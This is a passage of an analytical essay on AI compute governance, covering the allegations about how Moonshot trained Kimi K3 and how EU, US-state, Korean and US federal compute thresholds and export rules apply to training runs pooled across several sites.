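Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download them. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made two accusations against the company in a post on X.

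The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, to develop K3. Distillation means training a model on another model's output. The other accusation concerned GB300s, Nvidia systems with Blackwell chips that Chinese companies may not buy without a US licence. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes Kratsios as writing that Moonshot had acquired servers with these chips and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

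Later accounts have overstated this sentence. Kratsios wrote "likely", and he named K3 in the accusation about distillation, not in the one about Thailand. But in November the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, citing the White House, told the Hindustan Times that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand to train K3.

Doina Chiacu of Reuters reported on the day of the post that Moonshot had not immediately responded to the agency's request for comment. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the American claims entirely unfounded, according to *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. UDN adds that Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's business with corporate customers, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its progress to a new design. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the distillation charge in *Ministry of Commerce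 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Neither Huang's denial nor the ministry's covered who had used which chips in Thailand.

Journalists have since published two other accounts of where the computing power came from. Three people told The Information, an American technology publication, that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* adds that, according to the same report, the Blackwells were in the data centres of two Chinese firms, and Moonshot had to join servers across data centres because neither firm had enough of the chips.

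Bloomberg's sources instead described a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. According to The Next Web, the sources said these were H200s, an older type that the US government does license for sale to China. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement. It is unclear where the chips are. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 20,000 of them could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A person familiar with Moonshot also confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had a way to use Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them.

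All three accounts could be partly right if Moonshot used different chips for experiments, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In all three, Moonshot relied at least partly on machines that other companies owned. The claim that it trained K3 in Thailand remains an allegation, and the actual allegation is weaker than the version people usually repeat. A BIS spokesperson told Leo Schwartz of The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether firms such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips.

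Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, summarises a Bloomberg report on an August contract for 32 servers in Qingyang, in western China. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. Even if the documents are genuine, the contract came after K3's release, so it is not evidence of how Moonshot trained that model.

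### What ties chips to places

A cluster that people can use from anywhere still has to be built where enough power is available. Aolani's figures of more than 100 megawatts for about 48,000 chips work out to roughly 2.1 kilowatts of site capacity per chip. At that rate, 36,000 chips need about 75 megawatts, which has to reach the building before the chips can run.

Difficulty getting access to the grid is already slowing construction. Fortune (2026) quotes Eric Fan, the chief executive of Bridge Data Centres, as saying that differing state rules on grid expansion had delayed many American projects and that developers were looking abroad to fill the gap. Fan's company builds data centres in Asia, so he has an interest in making this claim. Malaysia plans to add up to 8 gigawatts of gas-fired power by 2030 to meet the demand. In India, too, Fedasiuk considers the grid and the physical ability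 to host chips the main obstacles.

Building takes time even where power is available. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts at several Malaysian sites, which should begin operating in the second half of 2027. That would power about 240,000 chips at 2.1 kilowatts each. However, a letter of intent is a weaker commitment than a construction contract, and Aolani had committed only about 80 megawatts in Malaysia for 2026.

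The chips themselves are scarce. Moonshot put new K3 subscribers on a waiting list because it lacked the capacity to serve them, and The Information's sources said the company was looking for more Blackwells to train its next model. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the same publication that Chinese-made AI chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and that buyers had to wait several months for them. Scarcity can also raise prices. The rent in the disputed Qingyang contract was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly four and a half times the American rate.

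Governments also decide where chips may go. Until recently, Nvidia could usually ship AI chips to Malaysia without an American licence, though Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 to send them on to other countries. The American rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A developer who planned around last year's rules may have a suitable building with enough power but no longer be able to get the chips for it.

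Smugglers have made these legal limits less reliable than the physical ones. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a report that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used thousands of Blackwells smuggled to China from data centres in Southeast Asia. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an unnamed American official says DeepSeek's Blackwells are probably in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, founder of Megaspeed, which was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

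According to Stan, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China. If that is right, export controls alone don't determine where a large cluster can be built. But smuggled chips need as much electricity as legal ones, and their owners don't get Nvidia's support.

### One run at several sites

There is good evidence that a single run can be split between sites at moderate scale, but little evidence at the largest scale. Google's four-region experiment and Covenant-72B both worked. OpenAI and Google have trained leading models in several data centres, but they haven't published how far apart the data centres were or how much efficiency was lost.

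If The Information's account of Kimi K3 is correct, Moonshot would be another example, and an important one, because it would have linked sites that it had not chosen for that purpose. The account omits the facts that matter most for judging it, such as the distance between the data centres, the speed of the connection and whether the linked servers did the main pretraining run. Linking two buildings in the same city would be far easier than linking data centres in different provinces.

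A cloud company can rent each of its sites to a different customer, so plans for several sites do not show that a single training run will span them. Aolani's 22,000 new chips will be in Malaysia and the Philippines, and its 500 megawatts will be spread over several places, but no report describes such a run across these sites.

A run can also use several sites one after another. The developer pauses training at one cluster, copies the latest checkpoint to another and continues there, so the sites need no fast connection during training. The feasibility study on the American supercomputer Frontier counted 14 bytes of memory per parameter during training. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, that comes to about 39 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about nine hours. The transfer would take less than 1% of the time of a three-month run, provided that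 the training data and a large enough cluster were already available at the new site.

### Which country's law applies

A training run can have legal ties to several countries at once. In the ByteDance deal, for example, almost every party is in a different country.

| Tie to a country | In the ByteDance deal | A rule that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the chips | Malaysia | Malaysia's permits for moving American chips onward |
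| Developer's seat | China | The US rule of November 2026 on computing for Chinese companies |
| Owner's seat | Aolani, founded in Singapore, with a Cayman Islands holding company | A partial exemption in the same US rule for recipients with American headquarters |
| Market for the model | Wherever ByteDance offers it | The EU's AI Act |

A company's seat is where it has its headquarters, though a law may also take into account who owns the company that signs the contract. The American rule of November 2026 also covers a customer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance could not avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Moving the chips from Malaysia to Indonesia would put them under another host government, but ByteDance would still be a Chinese customer. If ByteDance offered the resulting model in Europe, the AI Act's threshold would apply to the same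 total FLOP whichever of the two countries the chips were in.

Location therefore makes a legal difference under some rules but not others. The National Law Review points out that the November rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so under that rule a Chinese company could still rent chips inside the United States. The location of chips has also made the difference between lawful and unlawful use. In March 2026, Nvidia described ByteDance's use of Blackwells in Malaysia as legal, a few weeks after an American official had described DeepSeek's alleged use of them in China as a possible violation.

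Even the Malaysian half of that comparison has become uncertain, because BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited some overseas rentals, particularly where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre.

### What pooling does to the argument

The case against compute thresholds began with the premises that a developer can pool computing capacity from anywhere and that a training run therefore has no fixed place. The evidence supports the first premise if it means that the developer can be anywhere, but gives much less support to the idea that the chips can be, because they have to be where someone has found power, a building and a supplier.

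The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Pooling makes users less dependent on particular machines, but it does less to free those machines from their site. ByteDance's engineers could work from any office and change providers when a lease ended, but Aolani's machines would stay in Malaysia.

Pooling also does not reduce the number of chips that a run needs, since the arithmetic stays the same, and it may increase that number. Epoch AI estimated that training with DiLoCo across eight sites would take about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality. The table applies that factor to a 90-day run on B200s at 40% utilisation, with 2.1 kilowatts per chip.

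| Quality equal to a one-site run of | B200s at one site | Power at one site | B200s over eight sites | Power at each of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,430 | 3 MW | 2,140 | 0.6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 14,300 | 30 MW | 21,400 | 5.6 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 143,000 | 300 MW | 214,000 | 56 MW |

The factor of 1.5 comes from experiments on models much smaller than these, so the figures in the eight-site columns are rough estimates. A developer with very fast links could exchange gradients after every step and avoid most of the loss, but would have to pay for the links.

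A defender of the argument can point to the last column. Many modest sites are easier to find than one very large one, because a utility can usually supply 56 megawatts sooner than 300, and more existing buildings can take the load. On this view, the extra chips that pooling requires hardly matter, because the developer avoids the hardest part of the project, getting a huge amount of power to one place, and no single site looks exceptional.

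This reply is good, and it works best for smaller runs. Matching the quality of a 10^25 run would take about 270 chips at each of the eight sites, roughly the number in the disputed Qingyang contract if its 32 servers hold eight chips each. Many ordinary data centres could house that many, and neighbours or grid planners would have little reason to notice.

At 10^27 FLOP, each site would need about 27,000 chips, more than Aolani plans to install in Malaysia and the Philippines combined in early 2027. The developer would have to find eight sites of that size and obtain about 71,000 more chips than training at a single site would require.

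## Thresholds on the total compute used in training

Several laws set thresholds on the total compute used in a training run, regardless of where the computation happens. Pooling changes where it happens, so these thresholds directly test the argument's third premise, that a threshold works only on a run with a fixed location. The table lists the main rules.

| Rule | Number | In force | Does the place of training matter? |
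|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Since August 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Since August 2025 | No |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Since January 2026 | Not part of the definition |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | From January 2027 | Training in the state can bring a model in, but training elsewhere does not keep it out |
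| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | Since January 2026 | No, if there is an effect on the Korean market |
| US Executive Order 14110, model reports | More than 10^26 operations | October 2023 to January 2025 | Not part of the definition |

### The European Union's two numbers

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it on the EU market under their own name. A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks. The Act's definition contains no compute threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video. That much compute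 is typical for a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

The 10^23 FLOP mark is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not qualify, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

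The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results, but it has to comply while the European Commission considers the case. Safety measures aren't a valid ground for exemption, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

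These duties began on 2 August 2025, but according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

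### The rules at 10^26

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Because the rule counts integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, a developer can't escape it by switching to a whole-number format. The European rule mentions only floating-point operations.

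SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main duties, including publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk and reporting critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must write and publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, catastrophic risks include the risk of a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage.

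New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill defined the harms it covered more narrowly, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois legislators have taken up their own frontier AI bill, SB 315.

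South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree, the regulation that fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system must also meet all the other listed criteria, including the use of state-of-the-art technology. The Korean threshold is a total, although ZwillGen gives it as 10^26 operations "per second".

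Under the draft rules described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, developers of such systems have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, manage incidents and submit results to the government. The Korean government chose 10^26 partly because of the American standard. By the time the decree took effect, President Trump had revoked the federal order that introduced the figure, but California had adopted the same figure.

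That order, Executive Order 14110, was the first to set a compute threshold. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The reports covered the companies' training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order produced no permanent federal rule, so the 10^26 threshold now applies to American developers mainly through state law.

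### Whether a total needs a place

No current rule requires the computation to happen at one site. The rules differ in what connection a model must have to a jurisdiction to be regulated there.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), covers providers who place models on the Union market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The Act also sets no condition on the location of the chips used in training. Under Recital 106, a provider's copyright duty doesn't depend on the country where the training took place. A provider outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative inside it before offering a model there.

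A developer can have duties under EU law even if it never deals with European customers. Suppose a company outside the EU supplies a model to a second company, which builds it into a chatbot and offers the chatbot in Europe. The European Commission treats the first company as the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU. If the first company has excluded it, the second company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

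A company can therefore avoid the European rule by keeping a model off the European market, but not by moving the training. The rule would cover a model trained in Brazil and offered in Paris, but generally not one offered only in Brazil, even if it was trained entirely in Paris. Using a model only within a company doesn't always avoid the rule either, because the Commission counts a model as being on the market if internal processes that depend on it are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU.

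South Korea's rule is similar in that, according to Baker Botts, the draft decree extends the law to conduct abroad that affects the domestic market. California's definition of a frontier model does not specify where a model must be trained, though the Constitution limits the state's power over a company with no connection to California. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, so putting some of the chips in New York could only make the law more likely to apply.

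Executive Order 14110 had one threshold that did not depend on total compute alone, in its provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that this test required both 10^26 operations and a large cluster in a single data centre. A foreign customer who split the same training run between two data centres could have fallen outside it. Harned presents the single-site condition as if it limited the order's 10^26 threshold generally, but the duty to report on models was in a separate paragraph and depended only on total compute.

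The third premise is therefore true only of rules tied to a single site, such as the cloud provision. A run's total compute can be added up across sites, just as a company's annual sales can be added up across shops. An authority may struggle to learn the total when several parties hold the records, but the rule applies whether or not anyone reports the run.

### What counts toward 10^25

The European Commission defines training compute differently for its two thresholds. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, it uses a cumulative total of all computation that improves the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

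| Activity | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other changes to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Earlier training of a model whose parameters the developer starts from or merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
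| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger model in order to distil it | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Discarded samples count toward the total because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

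The same reasoning probably applies to the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, although the guidelines don't mention them by name. In the INTELLECT-2 project, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1.2 × 10^24 for updates during reinforcement learning and 4.8 × 10^24 for the attempts. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but it would be only 6.2 × 10^24 without the attempts. Machines far from the main cluster can generate the attempts, so a developer who counted only the main cluster's compute could miss almost half of the total in this example.

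Distillation can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company trains a model with 405 billion parameters and never offers it in Europe. It uses the model to generate a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 405 × 10^9 × 10^12, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. It then trains a second model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including those, which takes another 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The second model's total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of the threshold, because the compute used to train the first model doesn't count.

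Harned described this route around the threshold before the Commission published its guidelines, and doubted that it would always work because the EU can also classify models by their measured capabilities. That doubt still applies, but the Commission's guidelines confirm that the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the total. A company can use this route with a single data centre, so the gap has little to do with pooled computing.

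The guidelines don't say whether the total for a pooled training run includes compute used for work that the system rejects. During the training of Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants were active in each round, but the system accepted work from an average of only 16.9. The rejected work never changed the shared model, which is a reason to exclude it, but the compute used to generate synthetic data counts even when the data is discarded. If all participants worked at the same speed, including the rejected work would raise the total by about 44%, enough to move a run from just below the threshold to above it.

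### Later training by the same developer

A developer can't restart the compute count by labeling the next stage of training as a new model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main pretraining run, including work after release, as part of the same model's life. It also counts training that someone else does on the provider's behalf. A company that hired one contractor for pretraining in Canada and another for reinforcement learning in Singapore would still have to add together the compute both used.

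SB 53 similarly counts the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as Orrick explains. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The California law doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data before training, which the EU expressly counts, so the two laws could produce different totals for the same model.

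### When a modifier becomes the provider

Different rules apply when an independent company modifies someone else's model. The European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original did.

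The test is relative because the same amount of extra text takes more computation on a larger model. For a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. In this example, that would lower the limit by a factor of about 63, so a modifier has good reason to ask the original developer how much compute it used.

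A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a separate covered model, whatever the size of the original. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It counts the compute used in later modifications toward the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If one company uses 8 × 10^25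 operations and an independent company adds 3 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself, so on this reading neither would be a frontier developer.

### Estimates and notice

Developers have to notify the EU before a large run is finished, and often before it begins. The AI Act requires notice within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP or of it becoming known that it will. Because large runs need advance planning, the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total during training and throughout the model's life.

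The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the method. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and impose a fine.

Because the permitted error is 30%, an estimate near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can't show whether the true value exceeds it. A provider that estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have used just over 10^25. The true value is certain to exceed the threshold, assuming the error is within the permitted 30%, only if the estimate is above about 1.43 × 10^25. Apertus, with a count of 6.7 × 10^24, would be below the threshold even if that count were 30% too low.

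### Two totals

The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the same formula gives:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller total is 63 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model but below its threshold for systemic risk. The larger total is almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites a matching estimate for Llama 3.1 405B by the Austrian regulator RTR. Both totals are below the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and South Korea. The larger model would have needed more than 41 trillion training tokens to reach it.

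The larger model also shows how early the duty to notify can arise. Its training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. At the speed Meta reported for its cluster of 16,384 chips, that would take about 18 days without interruptions. A developer who knew the planned model size and amount of data would have had to notify the Commission before training began. Meta had no such duty because it released the model in July 2024, before these rules applied.

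### Four cases

The next table shows how the rules apply to four ways of organising a run, assuming that the developers offer each finished model in the EU.

| Case | Calculation | Total | Result in the EU | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | No |
| Three countries | 400 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | No |
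| University on a public supercomputer | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose model | No |
| Two developers in turn | 6.3 × 10^24 for the base model, 4 × 10^24 for further training | 1.03 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | No |

#### One site

When a single company trains a model on its own cluster and releases it, that company is clearly the model's provider. It would still be the provider if it rented the same number of chips from a cloud company, because renting out machines doesn't make their owner the model's provider.

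#### Three countries

Suppose the company divides its run equally between data centres in Norway, Japan and the United States. Each site performs 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. But the run produces a single model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so the company has to notify the Commission just as it would if it had used one site. The same applies to the higher thresholds. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed California's threshold even if the run were split into three parts of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

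Splitting a model's training across sites can raise its training compute above a threshold. With Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for DiLoCo, a model that would need 7 × 10^24 FLOP at one site would need 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP across eight. That would put it above the European threshold, though the model would be no better.

If independent organisations supply the machines in each country, someone still has to be the provider. The European Commission says this is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it could be the consortium itself. For Covenant-72B, the obvious candidate is the start-up Covenant AI, which chose the data and changed the training schedule. Training the model took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 threshold but far below 10^25. A project with no coordinator would be much harder to fit into these rules, but no project has yet trained a large model that way.

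#### A university on a public supercomputer

The university's model is the same size as the larger Apertus model and uses the same amount of training data. The place of training is irrelevant. Apertus, for example, was trained in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. If the university offers the model under its own name, the university is the provider. Running the supercomputer doesn't by itself make the computing centre the provider.

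Whether the university has any duties depends on how it releases the model. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used only for research before release, and placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supply is free of charge. The European Commission doesn't say when a university's free release counts as commercial. If the release does count, and the university uses a genuine open-source licence without charging for the model, it needs neither the technical documentation nor a representative in the EU. It still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

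These exemptions end at the systemic-risk threshold. If the university continued to train its model, another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the total to 10^25. Beyond that point, neither the open-source licence nor the use of public machines would exempt the university.

#### A base model trained further by someone else

In the last case, one developer releases a base model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and an independent company trains it for another 4 × 10^24. The company has used more than a third of the original compute, so it becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it also has to count the compute used to train the base model. The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes systemic risk, although neither party used 10^25 FLOP alone. The original developer's duties for the base model don't change.

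The two tests can leave nobody required to notify the Commission about a modified model that is above the threshold. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25. The addition is less than a third of the original compute, so by the indicative test the second company isn't a provider. The original developer isn't responsible either, because the model it offered was below the threshold and someone else made the change.

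The gap can arise only when the base model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A smaller model can't reach the threshold with an addition of up to a third, and a larger one is already covered. A chain of companies could widen the gap if each added less than a third to the compute of the model it received. Three successive additions of 30% would more than double the total. The Commission could respond by finding that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly, or by designating the model. It could also treat the companies as one if they were acting for the same developer.

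This gap arises only when the owner changes between stages of training, however many countries the training is spread over. Two independent companies could create it using the same chips in the same building.

### Changes to the numbers

The European Commission has already raised its threshold for general-purpose models from the 10^22 FLOP it proposed in its spring 2025 consultation (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025) to 10^23 in the final guidelines. The draft had relied partly on small models that universities and research groups had trained for research, and the Commission decided that these didn't represent the models it wanted to cover.

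Changing the 10^25 threshold takes a delegated act, a measure the Commission can adopt without a full revision of the law. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In the same month, specialists who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

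The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

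The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for its rules on high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November 2026) reports no new threshold, so the legal threshold appears to have still been 10^25 FLOP at that point.

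If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would not apply to any of the models in the four cases. The fallback limit for someone who modifies a systemic-risk model of unknown size would also rise, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The method of counting compute and the treatment of runs at several sites would stay the same.

California may change its definition too. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update it. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) suggest that an update would not necessarily raise the threshold. In them, legislators warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

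## Thresholds on clusters and on rented capacity

A law can also set its limit on the computing capacity that someone owns or rents out. Such a rule can apply before any training starts, or even if none ever does. But the authorities first have to decide which machines to add together, which they don't have to do for a limit on total FLOP. For example, an owner of 150,000 H100s has a capacity of about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the machines are split equally between two data centres and the rule counts each centre separately, each has a capacity of about 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

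In 2023 the US federal government applied its threshold to the machines in a single data centre. Since November 2026 it has also had an export rule based on the capacity that one data centre, or several linked ones, provides to companies from China and certain other countries.

### The 2023 cluster rule

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, its network ran at more than 100 gigabits per second and its peak speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of about 101,000 H100s would just pass that speed, and could in about a month train a model just large enough to require reporting.

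The single-site condition was easy to avoid, at least on paper. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two data centres had no cluster to report, although the two together could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. The company would still have had to report the model.

It is also not obvious where one data centre ends. A company that trained a model across several nearby buildings, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, could have argued that each building was a separate data centre.

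The networking condition excluded machines that would struggle to train a model together. This made sense for ordinary data parallelism, but Google's later four-region experiment needed only 2–5 gigabits per second. Harned warned in 2024 that distributed methods might let developers train leading models without triggering the rules on clusters. His examples included DiPaCo, a Google method that trains different parts of a model at different sites.

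Harned also points out that SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, used the same speed and networking figures but did not require a single data centre. The bill would therefore have counted two sites together if the connection between them was fast enough, but separately if it was slow, even if they trained one model with DiLoCo.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to turn the order's reporting duties into a permanent system. It kept the 10^20 threshold but raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so a cluster with 200-gigabit connections would no longer have counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the proposal.

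### TPP and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

American export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The rating multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its rating is 990 × 16, or 15,840. In 8-bit arithmetic it performs about 1,980 trillion, and 1,980 × 8 gives the same rating. The cluster rule did not correct for shorter numbers in this way.

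The Commerce Department's BIS used TPP in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit for small orders as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. For many other countries, BIS would normally have approved licences up to a national cap.

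SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, called the rule complex and parts of it impractical. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS removed the country tiers, the exception for small orders and a control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. It kept its control over chips that companies make abroad with American technology.

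### The November 2026 rule

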